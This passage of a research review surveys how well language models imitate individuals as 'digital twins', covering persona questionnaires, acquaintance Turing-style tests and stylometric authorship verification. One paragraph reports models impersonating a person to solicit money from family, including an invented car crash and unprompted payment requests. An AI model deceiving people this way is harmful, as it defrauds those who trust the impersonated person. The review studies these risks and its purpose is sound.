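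*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated students with attention problems, points out that many questionnaire statements share no vocabulary with the persona description. For example, a model whose description mentions trouble maintaining attention also has to respond to a statement about avoiding new challenges through lack of confidence. To answer such statements consistently, the model needs some knowledge of which characteristics tend to occur together in people. To imitate a particular person, it would also need to know how that person differs from the type.

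A model's failure to match its assigned traits on a questionnaire is more informative than its success. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral a person's actual trait scores, the models' answers still drifted towards ordinary values for at least some of the people with unusually high or low scores. These were small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they couldn't reliably reproduce a profile that the prompt stated in numbers.

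Larger models have had trouble with particular traits. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built TRAIT, a test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions, and found that prompts had limited success in producing low conscientiousness or high psychopathy. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, found something similar when they asked GPT-4o-mini for low, medium and high levels of each Big Five trait, on a scale from 12 to 60. The low setting brought neuroticism down to 13.5, almost the minimum, but conscientiousness only to 26.5 and openness to 29.1. The training that makes a model a careful, helpful assistant is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the same model reached 55.1 on neuroticism at the high setting. A model imitating a disorganized person may seem tidier than that person, even when the description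 clearly says the person is disorganized.

### Whether an assigned trait lasts

A questionnaire given straight after the persona description tests the model when it follows that description most closely. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested how personas hold up across repeated runs and over a long conversation. Instead of Big Five traits, they assigned low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms, and they included a default condition with no persona description. They tested seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote an account of a working day and then completed a clinical questionnaire about itself, scored from 0 to 36. Three models that had not seen the persona description read the account and rated its author on the observer's version of the same questionnaire.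 On a sample of 20 accounts, the three models' scores agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

Over 3,473 runs, the average self-report was 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one. To see where the differences came from, the researchers split each score into parts:

score = overall average + persona + model + prompt format + remainder.

The persona accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variance in self-reports and 89.5 per cent in observer ratings. The prompt format (the same content given in words, as ratings or as a paraphrase) accounted for less than 1 per cent of either.

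Those percentages depend on how far apart the personas are. The study compared people with almost no symptoms to people with severe ones, and real individuals usually differ by much less. If the personas had been a third as far apart, with all else equal, the persona's share of the self-report variance would have been about 57 per cent. Prompt format had a small effect overall but a sizeable one on the moderate persona, which scored 21.1 when the description used words such as "often" and 15.1 when it used numerical ratings. For the high persona the difference was smaller and went the other way, 28.2 against 30.1, so the two effects partly cancelled out in the overall figure. Although the study's main finding is stability, the six-point difference for the moderate persona is more than half the distance between it and the high one.

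The researchers then had the personas talk for 18 turns with a neutral partner that only asked simple follow-up questions. Self-reports barely changed, but observer ratings fell between turns 6 and 18, from 17.5 to 14.0 for the high persona and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate one. The high persona's rating fell most for GPT 5.1, by 5.5 points, and least for Claude, by 1.6. A model could therefore keep describing itself as severely inattentive while sounding less so.

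Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest several explanations other than a weakening persona. The conversation may have moved away from subjects where inattention would show, and the raters, who read the whole conversation up to that point, may have judged longer texts differently.

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, a follow-up with simulated students, showed raters only the latest three exchanges, so the amount of text they judged didn't keep growing. The high persona's ratings still fell by 4.0 points over nine exchanges of free conversation. When the researchers instead asked fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, the ratings fell by only 0.1. Evidently the model could still express the trait when the questions drew it out. But fixed questions may also remind a model of its role, so the result doesn't show that the persona would survive an ordinary chat, where friends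 rarely ask about each other's symptoms.

In the follow-up, self-reports varied most for moderate personas. The standard deviation across models, prompt formats and runs was 5.0 points for the moderate student and 1.8 for the high one. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that training text contains many descriptions of clear cases and few of borderline ones, or that borderline ADHD really is more variable. Vague wording could also contribute, since "sometimes" leaves more room for interpretation than "almost always".

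The default student, whose description said only "You are a student", scored 18.2 on the questionnaire, almost the same as the moderate student's 18.0. Observers, however, gave the default student 4.4 and the moderate one 16.6. A self-report near 18 therefore can't show whether the model has taken in a moderate description or was given no trait description. Most twins would fall in this moderate range, where a questionnaire is least able to confirm a persona.

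Circumstances can shift a model's answers too. Yu and colleagues placed four models and two agent frameworks (software that has a model act through assigned roles and steps) in six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or job loss. They gave each a 60-item Big Five questionnaire before and after. When GPT-4o-mini had no assigned personality, its neuroticism score rose 11.6 points after a divorce and its extraversion score fell 10.3. Claude Sonnet 4's scores changed even more.

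Traits are supposed to stay fairly constant through events such as divorce, so although some reaction is reasonable, a shift of a quarter of the scale is large. The results for locations are harder to defend. When GPT-4o-mini ran in AutoGen, one of the agent frameworks, conscientiousness dropped by nearly 20 points for several locations, compared with a typical drop of about 2 when the model ran on its own. The software around a model can evidently matter more than the place named in the prompt. Yu and colleagues also conclude that models overreact compared with people, but their figures don't support a precise comparison. Claude's coefficient for divorce is among the smallest in their table, which is hard to reconcile with the drops of more than 12 points they describe.

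An assigned personality seemed to dampen the effect. With a preset level of neuroticism, GPT-4o-mini's score changed by at most about 6 points after a divorce, rising from a low level and falling from a high one. This is partly because a score of 55 out of 60 has little room to rise. Still, a description that specifies a person's traits may make a twin's answers change less after such an event than those of a model with no description.

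### Working out a person's traits from their posts

In all these tests, the researchers tell the model what the traits are. Someone building a twin often has only the person's writing, so the model has to infer the rest. In Di Cursi and colleagues' Facebook test, the models worked from the posts of 125 people, typically about 870 words per person.

The measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and true scores on a 1-to-5 scale. For openness, GPT-4 had an error of 0.50 when it answered one statement at a time. A baseline that drew scores at random from a large population survey had an error of 0.68, so the posts seem to have improved GPT-4's predictions.

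However, drawing at random is a poor way to guess. If scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives errors about 29 per cent smaller than drawing at random from the same curve, which would reduce the error of 0.68 to about 0.48. This figure is only approximate because the Facebook users were more open than the general population, but a constant guess would have done roughly as well as GPT-4. Gemma and Llama allow a more direct comparison, since both had an error of 0.47 without seeing any posts.

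GPT-4's error also varied with how open the users were. Di Cursi and colleagues split the users by their true scores and found an error of about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest openness, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the top quarter. The error for the lowest quarter was worse than the random baseline's overall figure. A model that gave nearly everyone a fairly high score would produce this pattern, and it would also look accurate on average because the sample's median was 4.25 out of 5.

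Posts did help in some cases. GPT-4 came closer to people's real agreeableness when it had their posts, particularly for the least agreeable quarter. Llama's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68, though mostly because its answers without posts were so far off. More text didn't reliably help. As GPT-4 received longer portions of the six longest collections, its error fell for some people and traits but rose or fluctuated for others. Facebook posts may contain little evidence of traits such as tidiness.

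### Whether a twin's score means what a person's score means

Even if a twin had much better information and got a person's score about right, researchers would still want to know whether they can use that score as they would the person's own, for example to study whether conscientious people save more. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, start from a strict definition of validity, under which a test measures a trait only if differences in the trait cause differences in the answers. A person's sociability leads to their answer to a question about parties, whereas a twin's answer comes from the text of its description and whatever the model associates with that text. For example, a model told that someone is 65 may answer as if they were retired or in poor health.

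Zhang and Ma used four recent models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, to imitate people from two large American datasets. They left each person's Big Five answers out of the description and varied the rest, from demographics alone to everything else the person had told the researchers. The fullest descriptions worked best. A selection of facts related to the Big Five did nearly as well, while demographics alone did much worse. This suggests that the relevance of the facts in a description matters more than their number.

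The twins' profile correlations were higher than their item-level correlations in every condition. A profile correlation measures whether a twin's answers rise and fall across the statements as the person's do. An item-level correlation measures whether, on a single statement, the twins of people who agreed with it agree more than the twins of people who didn't. High profile correlations are easier to achieve because nearly everyone agrees more readily with "is a reliable worker" than with "starts quarrels". A model that reproduced only this pattern would match most people's profiles fairly well without distinguishing any two of them. The item-level correlation is therefore the better measure of whether the twins capture differences between individuals.

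The twins' answers also varied less than people's. They tended to be too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones, though fuller descriptions reduced the problem.

To find out whether the questionnaire works the same way for twins and people, Zhang and Ma drew it as a network. Each statement is a point, and a line joins two statements whose answers go together after accounting for the answers to the others. Zhang and Ma then checked whether the statements fall into the same groups for twins as for people, and whether each statement is as central to its group for twins as for people. They measured how central a statement is by adding up the strengths of its links to the other members of its group.

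On the BFI, Gemma 4 reproduced the expected five groups with every kind of description, and the other models did so in some conditions. But no twins matched people on how central the statements were, and more than half of the statements differed significantly. Links between statements were often stronger among the twins. People's answers about a trait are less consistent. Someone may talk a lot and still dread parties, whereas a twin that has picked up "extrovert" from the description may answer both questions as an extrovert would. The twins did somewhat better on a second questionnaire, which 702 people answered during the pandemic, with differences in fewer than half of the statements. However, the people's own answers to that questionnaire did not fall neatly into five groups either, so the standard of comparison was less clear.

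Zhang and Ma compared the word associations of people and three small models, using terms from personality theory and two other areas of psychology. The broad groupings of words partly agreed, but fewer than half of the words appeared in both the human and the model networks. This also suggests that people and models can get similar questionnaire scores while connecting ideas differently, although testing only small models may have exaggerated the difference.

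Zhang and Ma advise researchers to treat a twin's score as one model's prediction about a person, not a measurement of that person. A sample of real answers can improve these predictions. When they used real BFI answers from some participants to correct the twins of the others, the average trait scores aligned with the participants' averages, and the links between traits and other psychological scales became more like those in the human data. The item-level correlations hardly changed. Adding the same correction to every twin's answer to "Talks a lot" can fix the average, but it leaves the twins in the same order, so a quiet person's twin that was rated too talkative still ranks too high.

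## Conversation tests judged by people who know the person

A language model can reproduce a person's questionnaire scores and still sound nothing like them. Some researchers therefore ask the person's friends and colleagues to chat with the model, or read its replies, and decide whether it is the person they know.

### Why an acquaintance is a harder judge

These tests adapt the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. As Wellyanto and colleagues recount, Turing's interrogator exchanges written messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be her, and has to decide which is the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong just as often. Modern versions usually drop the woman, and the judge decides only whether the partner is human. In experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 with a persona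 prompt for a human in 73 per cent of games.

A judge who reads a message should weigh how likely it would be from the person against how likely it would be from an impersonator:

p(message | the person) / p(message | an impersonator).

A stranger can estimate the top of this fraction only from what people in general write, so almost any sensible remark fits. Suppose a twin of Ilse, the invented nurse who cycles to work, writes that the drive in was awful this morning. A stranger will see an ordinary complaint, but a colleague who knows that Ilse has no car will put the top close to zero.

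In practice, a twin would also have to convince acquaintances, who receive the emails an assistant writes in someone's name and are the obvious targets for fraud. When Shi and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to imitate a particular person and ask for money, it told the person's mother about a car crash and a concussion, then asked for help with a medical bill of over $2,000. Many models refused direct requests to do this, but they asked for money without being told to if the prompt included the name of a payment account.

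Ng, Tse and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?*, ran an early test with acquaintances as judges. They recruited ten people and at least seven acquaintances of each. The person and a model supplied with that person's background answered the same written questions, and each acquaintance read ten pairs of answers and tried to pick the human one. When the model was the best of the seven systems tested, which used OpenAI's tool for making custom chatbots, acquaintances chose its answer in about 48 per cent of pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The average over all seven systems was 43 per cent.

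The imitation may have looked closer to perfect than it was, because the researchers had corrected the spelling and evened out the capitalization in every answer, which removed much of what friends recognize. They also set the questions in advance, since a judge in a live chat could expose a machine by asking what time it was. The models, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did better on questions about the person's life (about 47 per cent on average) than on general questions about logic or ethics (39 per cent). This may be because GPT-4 had written the personal questions to fit the same background information given in the models' prompts.

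### Three-minute chats with one partner

IMPersona, a study by Shi and colleagues, had 114 judges and 12 imitated people. A judge texted for three minutes with either the person or a model imitating them. Each chat started from a set topic. Some topics called for personal knowledge, such as a favourite trip with friends, and others didn't, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The judge then rated the chat partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human), gave a reason, and was told which it was before the next chat. The software timed the models' replies to match the person's typing speed.

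The judges rated about 1,000 chats. The table shows the share in which they thought the partner was the real person. "Memory" means the layered memory unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Chat partner | Taken for the person | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.4% | 2.2 |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 12.5% | 3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0% | 4.0 |
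| Llama 3.1 8B, 500 training examples, with memory | 25.4% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4,000 examples, with memory | 35.1% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all examples, no memory | 42.1% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all examples, ordinary retrieval | 40.8% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all examples, with memory | 44.4% | 4.8 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 2.7 |

Judges mistook the real people for an AI in almost 30 per cent of chats, so a perfect copy would pass about 70 per cent of the time. The best model's pass rate was 26 percentage points lower. That gap is nearly five times its standard error, so the judges as a group could tell the model from the person, even though it often fooled individual judges.

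Adding memory to fine-tuning on all the examples raised the score by only 2.3 points. The standard error of that difference is about 6.6 points, so memory may have helped, had no effect or done some harm. The evidence for fine-tuning is stronger, since the fully trained Llama beat the best prompted model by 17 points even without memory. But no Llama was tested with only a prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Llama trained on 500 examples only tied with Claude, although Shi and colleagues write that that many can be enough to beat the best prompted models.

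The standard errors are probably too small, because they were calculated as if every chat were an independent trial. Each judge rated about nine chats, and a judge who is quick to suspect a machine will be quick to suspect one in all nine. Some of the paper's counts are also wrong. For example, it lists 93 chats for the version without memory and reports a figure of 42.1 per cent, but no whole number out of 93 gives that percentage. Both problems are reasons to ignore the small gaps in the table, but neither casts doubt on the large ones.

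The chats averaged six or seven messages, counting both sides (about 6,500 messages over 1,000 chats), so a judge often had only three or four messages from the partner to go on. With so little text, even an imitation that contradicts itself can pass as the real person. In one chat about skipping classes, the fully trained model with memory wrote that the number it had skipped was "insane", and two messages later that it hadn't skipped any. When the judge mentioned having skipped theatre and other humanities classes, the model expressed disgust at both. The judge was certain that this was the real person, citing the partner's attitude towards humanities, even though the judge had brought up that subject.

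Judges reported how close they were to the person and how often the two of them texted. Of these, only texting frequency significantly predicted how accurately they spotted the imitation. Even close friends and siblings did poorly if they seldom exchanged messages with the person. The judge's experience with AI also mattered. A sister who always phones her brother may know him well but not know how he types, so "acquaintance" is too broad a category for a test of written messages.

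Judges detected the models most reliably by asking about current events, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or about where their conversation partner was and what was going on there, because the models had no access to this information. These questions had little to do with the person being imitated, so detecting a model this way doesn't show how well it imitates that person. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work because the models stayed in character, and standard tricks for making a chatbot misbehave seldom worked.

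### Ranking six replies

Guo and colleagues compared acquaintances with strangers as judges. Their Individual Turing Test, published in March 2026, uses single replies to 60 questions instead of a conversation. Half of the questions were small talk, such as "What news did you see recently?", and half were about opinions, such as whether the person cares more about facts or opinions in the news. A volunteer answered all of them, and so did five systems based on Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers built using ten years of the volunteer's messages. One system used LoRA fine-tuning, one used retrieval, one used a memory system, and the other two combined LoRA with retrieval or memory.

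Judges saw the six replies in shuffled order and ranked them by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. (The researchers excluded immediate relatives.) Another five were strangers who had read a short profile covering the volunteer's work, education and demographic details. For each source of replies, Guo and colleagues calculated a selection rate:

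selection rate = first places for that source / all first places.

If nobody could tell the replies apart, each source would get about one sixth.

The friends ranked the volunteer's own replies first more often than those of any system. In a direct comparison, they preferred the volunteer's replies to those of the best system, memory plus LoRA, with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that if the replies were equally good, an advantage this large would appear about six times in a thousand. The strangers instead ranked the replies of the system with memory but no fine-tuning well above the volunteer's, with a p-value below one in ten million.

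The two groups also disagreed about the systems. The friends ranked the combined systems first, LoRA alone next, and the systems that used only retrieval or only memory last. Retrieval plus LoRA ranked above retrieval alone in 69 per cent of comparisons and above LoRA alone in 61 per cent. So the type of system that the strangers preferred to the real person was among the least convincing to the person's friends. A developer who used strangers as judges might therefore choose a worse system, as well as overestimate how convincing the systems are.

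The p-values need the same caution as the standard errors in IMPersona, because they were calculated as if repeated judgements by the same seven friends and five strangers were independent. There was also only one volunteer, so the results may partly reflect that person's way of writing. Strangers might find a polished chatbot more human than someone who writes unusually terse messages, but not more human than someone who writes in full sentences.

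Strangers saw the same six replies as the friends, one from the volunteer and five from closely related models, and didn't pick out the human one. This counts against another possible objection, that friends could simply pick the odd one out without recognizing the volunteer.

Fine-tuning mainly helped with everyday chat, where brevity and informal phrasing matter most, while retrieval and memory helped more with questions of opinion. Guo and colleagues give the example of a question about favourite films and television. The LoRA model's reply named mysteries and science fiction and returned the question. Retrieval without LoRA gave action and fantasy, such as *The Lord of the Rings*, in less personal wording. Retrieval with LoRA produced a brief reply of mostly science fiction, such as *Interstellar*.

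The example does not clearly show that the archive helps with opinions. Retrieval alone and retrieval with LoRA gave different genres, and the paper does not include the volunteer's own answer to this question. Naming a film makes a reply sound better informed whether or not the volunteer likes the film. The friends' rankings are better evidence because friends may know the volunteer's tastes, but they too were judging plausibility and had no correct answers to check against.

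### The person and an impersonator in one chat room

The Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues published in November 2026, has three players, as Turing's imitation game did. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two people labelled X and Y. One is the target, a friend whose name the interrogator knows, and the other is an impersonator pretending to be that friend. The interrogator then says which is the target and how confident they are.

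The players plan a response to an invented emergency, such as getting a 1,000-pound baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper or defusing a bomb in a museum. The rules forbid unrelated personal questions, because asking what you gave someone for their last birthday would end the game at once. The researchers hoped this would make interrogators rely on how their friend talks and thinks. But it also removes much of an acquaintance's advantage and prevents the kind of question that exposed the models in IMPersona.

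To find out how hard the game is without a machine, the researchers first had 30 students play it in groups of three friends, with each student taking each role once. A correct guess earned the interrogator and the target $5 each, and a wrong one earned the impersonator $10. Interrogators identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 39 to 73 per cent), so they may have been guessing. But their stated confidence averaged about 80 per cent, and even those who guessed wrong averaged 72 per cent.

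Closeness may help both the interrogator and the impersonator, since a close friend knows which habits to look for and which to fake. In the group with the strongest friendships, the interrogators were wrong in all three rounds. In the two groups with the next strongest friendships, they were right in every round. Ten groups are too few to establish a pattern.

In interviews after the game, most groups mentioned the same kinds of evidence: word choice, spelling, punctuation and emoji habits, and how organized and sociable someone seemed. They rarely mentioned values or demographic details, perhaps because the game's task, rescuing an elephant, gave players little reason to reveal things like their politics.

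The researchers then tested a machine that imitated the paper's lead author. Ten pairs of his friends took part, all men who had known him for two to 13 years. They didn't know that an AI was involved. In the first round, the machine took the author's place as the target while one friend impersonated him and the other judged. The second round was an ordinary game that helped keep up the deception. In the third, each friend chatted separately with the real author and the machine.

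The judges chose the machine over the human friend in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the machine in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. If the judges had tossed coins, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur about 34 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about 26 per cent of the time. The confidence intervals are wide, at 40 to 89 per cent and 43 to 82 per cent. The machine could therefore be much better than a friend at imitating the author, or somewhat worse. It could also be easy to tell from the author, or slightly more convincing than he was.

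Even with more rounds, a win over the friend would not show that the machine imitated the author well. The author was absent from the first round, so the judges were only choosing the better of two impersonators, who could both have been poor. The friend also improvised from memory, while the machine could search ten years of messages.

The order of the rounds is another problem. The machine was always the target in the first round and the impersonator in the third, and both friends had already read its messages by then. The author also had to run two chats at once in the third round, while a separate copy of the machine handled each one. This distraction may have made the author harder to recognize, which would have made the machine's results look better.

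Just before revealing the deception, the researchers asked whether any player might have been an AI. Six of the 20 friends said they had been suspicious. The question could have prompted some of those answers, and nobody checked how many people would say the same after a game with only human players. None of the six mentioned the timing of the messages. The machine took about 25 seconds to reply, close to the human median of 26.

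The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. They recognized the author's habits in the machine's messages but found them exaggerated, and six participants noticed repetition. One friend pointed out that "Yo bruh" had appeared three times in the same format, and another kept seeing a laughing emoji followed by a sweating one.

The machine let an insult pass, and one friend said that its messages sounded like the author but that the author would have been more proactive. Some comments describe faults of chatbots in general, such as a message that answered everything at once like a closing paragraph, or a vague reply to a direct question.

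The machine also missed chances to use information it had about the author. One friend recognized the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The machine was given the same exchange and didn't follow up on it. In another game, it mentioned the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, and the friend wondered whether the author had ever been to New York. To mention a shared trip at the right moment, the machine would need to identify the friend and have a record of what the two had done together, but its data pooled messages to nearly 3,000 people, with names removed.

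These remarks come from interviews after the game, and people who had guessed wrong gave some of the same explanations. Of the seven judges who chose the machine over the author, five said they had relied on writing style and four mentioned personality. The comments are a good guide to what friends notice, but they can't establish which faults made the machine lose a round.

### How many rounds it would take

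Suppose that friends can really pick the author over the machine 65 per cent of the time, as they did in the third round. The number of rounds needed to distinguish this from guessing is approximately

n = [(1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.65 · 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5)]² ≈ 85.

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With the exact binomial test that Wellyanto and colleagues used, the number of rounds needed is closer to 90. In a study of 20 rounds, friends would have to be right at least 15 times for a significant result. If their true rate of being right were 65 per cent, that would happen only about a quarter of the time.

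Showing that friends can't tell the difference takes still more rounds. Finding no difference in 20 rounds is weak evidence, because a test that short would usually miss one even if friends were right 65 per cent of the time. Estimating their accuracy to within 5 percentage points would take about 385 rounds.

Few people have 90 friends who know their writing well and have never seen the system, so a larger study would have to imitate many people. Its results would also be more general, since those for one man who built his own twin may not apply to anyone else. But rounds about the same person are not fully independent, because some people are easier to imitate than others. With nine judges for each person and a correlation of 0.05 between their results (a guess), the required number of judges rises by a factor of 1 + (9 − 1) · 0.05 = 1.4, from 90 to about 126. The study would then need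 14 imitated people, only two more than IMPersona had.

### Recognizing a machine and recognizing a friend

The pass rate of 44 per cent in IMPersona and the machine's 35 per cent against the author in the Personal Imitation Game are not on the same scale. A perfect copy would score about 70 per cent in the first study and 50 per cent in the second. To put them on one scale, imagine that an IMPersona judge has reached a verdict on one chat with the real person and one with the best model, and now has to say which was real. If the verdicts differ, the judge goes with them. If they agree, the judge tosses a coin. This gives the right answer with probability

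0.5 + (0.705 − 0.444) / 2 = 0.63,

close to the 0.65 in the Personal Imitation Game. For the prompted Claude, it would be 0.73. The conversion is crude, because a judge who saw the two side by side could compare them in more detail, and the topics and lengths of the chats differed. Still, the two results are compatible, and the one from IMPersona rests on far more chats.

The three designs suit different questions. Chats with a single partner resemble an unexpected message from someone you know, but the pass rate depends on how suspicious the judges are, so it means little without knowing how often real people pass. Ranking replies compares methods of building a twin efficiently, because each judgement covers all of them, but judges can't ask follow-up questions. Only the three-player game compares a machine with a human impersonator. With enough players, it could show whether a twin has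 learned more about someone than their friends know.

None of the studies tested a model of the wrong person as a control. Shi and colleagues, for example, could have let some judges chat with a model trained on another participant's messages but presented under their friend's name. If that model had passed nearly as often as the right one, the pass rate would mostly reflect a casual, human-sounding texting style, which the 12 participants may well have shared. The email assistant that Nicolicioiu and colleagues built passed a check of this kind, but software did the judging.

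All the models in these three studies date from 2024, although two of the papers appeared in 2026. Google has withdrawn Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed the message archive at the end of the study as planned, so nobody can repeat their games with the same system. Newer models may well do better, and some of the signs that judges relied on are now less reliable. For example, a model with web search can look up the halftime show, though it still can't report the weather outside its friend's window unless someone connects it to the friend's phone.

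Judges in an experiment also behave differently from people who receive an ordinary message. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people usually assume their partner is who they claim to be, so a twin that goes undetected in a game about catching impostors should have an easier time in everyday use. But everyday use lasts longer than ten minutes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports finding no published study in which judges dealt with a twin for weeks or months, although long-term users of AI companions often complain about failures of memory and continuity. It proposes recording how long each twin lasts before someone detects it, while separately controlling the number of days, the number of exchanges and the variety of situations. Even a small risk of exposure adds up. If each exchange carried a 1 per cent chance, a twin would go undetected through ten exchanges about 90 per cent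 of the time, but through a hundred only about 37 per cent of the time.

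## Comparing generated text with the person's own writing

Software can compare an imitation with thousands of words that the person wrote, while a friend will seldom read more than a few messages and may notice that one sounds wrong without knowing why. *Stylometry* measures habits such as word choice, punctuation and sentence length to identify a writer. *Authorship verification* uses such measurements to judge whether the same person wrote two texts.

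### From habits to a likelihood ratio

Many verification methods count common words, punctuation marks and short runs of characters, because people choose what they write about but hardly anyone decides how often to write "of" or whether to put a comma before "but". Others use a neural network trained on the work of many writers to turn texts by the same person into similar vectors.

Both approaches produce a similarity score, which means little until one knows how often such scores occur. Forensic scientists therefore calculate a likelihood ratio:

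LR = p(score | one author wrote both texts) / p(score | two authors wrote them).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone compares a disputed email with emails that Ilse, the invented nurse, certainly wrote, and gets a score of 0.8. In tests on texts of known authorship, about 30 per cent of pairs by the same author get a score near 0.8, compared with 3 per cent of pairs by different authors. Dividing 30 by 3 gives a likelihood ratio of 10, which has a base-10 logarithm of 1. A negative logarithm would be evidence of different authors, and one near zero would be almost no evidence either way. The ratio is not the probability that Ilse wrote the email, because that also depends on other evidence. If the other evidence had put the odds that she wrote it at 1 to 100, the comparison would raise them only to 1 to 10.

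Human impersonators tend to copy the habits they notice. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then wrote to her family and friends as her for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit. Forensic linguists could still tell his writing from hers because the two used semicolons for different functions in the sentence.

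### Five samples and a summary

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could imitate an ordinary person's style from five samples. They collected news articles, emails, forum posts and blog posts by 400 people and set aside about 40,000 texts for testing. GPT-4.1 summarized each one. Six other models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) then wrote a new text from each summary, with five randomly chosen texts by the same author in the prompt. Authorship verification software compared each new text with the original.

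Four of the models also did the task without any samples, which makes them generic models for this purpose. The table gives the average share of their texts that the software attributed to the original author.

| Genre | Authors | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 94% | 96% |
| Emails | 150 | 85% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 53% | 61% |
| Blog posts | 100 | 9% | 19% |

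The models seemed to imitate journalists almost perfectly, and they did nearly as well when given none of the journalists' writing. One reason is that the software compared two texts with the same content. Wang and colleagues also point out that news and email follow stricter conventions, while bloggers and forum users write informally and differ more from one another. In a formal genre, a generic text is already close to what most people would write.

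Much of the difference between genres therefore existed before the models saw any samples. The samples added 8 to 11 percentage points for emails, forum posts and blog posts. But they eliminated three quarters of the failures in email and only about a tenth of those in blogs.

Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference, but choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. In a follow-up with three models, separate software ranked all the candidates by how likely they were to have written each imitated email. The right person was in the top five 69 per cent of the time with random samples and 36 per cent with samples on the same topic. Wang and colleagues suspect that a narrow selection shows too little of the writer's range. Retrieval systems also select passages largely by topic, so they may improve a twin's facts while making its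 style less like the person's.

### Imitations under forensic methods

Zeng and Nini tried to reproduce what an amateur impostor might do. They gave GPT-4o samples of one person's writing and asked it to rewrite somebody else's text in the same style. The samples came from collections of company emails, text messages and chats, and tweets. Within each collection, every imitation rewrote the same text, so differences in content couldn't explain differences in the results.

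The simplest of their four prompts was a one-sentence instruction. In the second, GPT-4o wrote its own detailed instructions after analyzing the samples. The third told it to act as an expert mimic and listed features to watch, such as rare words and typing errors. In the fourth, it drew up three plans, voted for one, wrote five drafts and voted again.

The researchers then used six established verification methods to compare the generated text with the target's real writing. Three were neural, and the other three relied on countable features. For the feature-based methods, the researchers first replaced content words, such as nouns and verbs, with part-of-speech labels so that a shared topic could not produce a match.

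The great majority of the log-likelihood ratios were negative, which is evidence of a different author. Ratios from one neural method, AdHominem, mostly stayed near zero, which is inconclusive. The evidence was weakest for emails and strongest for tweets. No prompt did consistently better than the one-sentence instruction.

Two of the neural methods, LUAR and STAR, rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. For emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69 per cent higher for imitations than for human writing. A likely reason is that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it imitated, who often repeated words and phrases. If so, these methods were partly detecting machine-written text, and an imitation could have matched much of a person's style and still been rejected. Also comparing each imitation with other people's writing,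 as the developers of the email assistant Panza did, would show whether it had picked up any of that person's style.

Wang and colleagues and Zeng and Nini both used GPT-4o and emails from the energy company Enron, but 96 per cent of the imitations passed in Wang and colleagues' study, while most failed in Zeng and Nini's. Wang and colleagues trained their own verifiers and compared each imitation with a real email that had the same content. Zeng and Nini took the content from another person's email, whose phrasing may have survived the rewriting, and some of their methods ignored content words altogether. Their study is better evidence about style, because an imitation could not pass by matching the subject matter.

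### Passing by copying

Gupta and Ishihara repeated the exercise in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), using six models available at the start of that year. In each prompt, they gave the model three Amazon reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They used LUAR to turn the texts into vectors and measured the distances between them. Two reviews by the same person were typically 0.20 apart and two by different people 0.37, and a threshold of 0.265 best separated the two cases.

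The 100 reviewers were unusually consistent writers. Gupta and Ishihara had selected them so that any two reviews by the same person fell below that threshold, so a perfect imitation should nearly always have passed. Gemini 3 Pro passed in 32.5 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5 per cent. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed.

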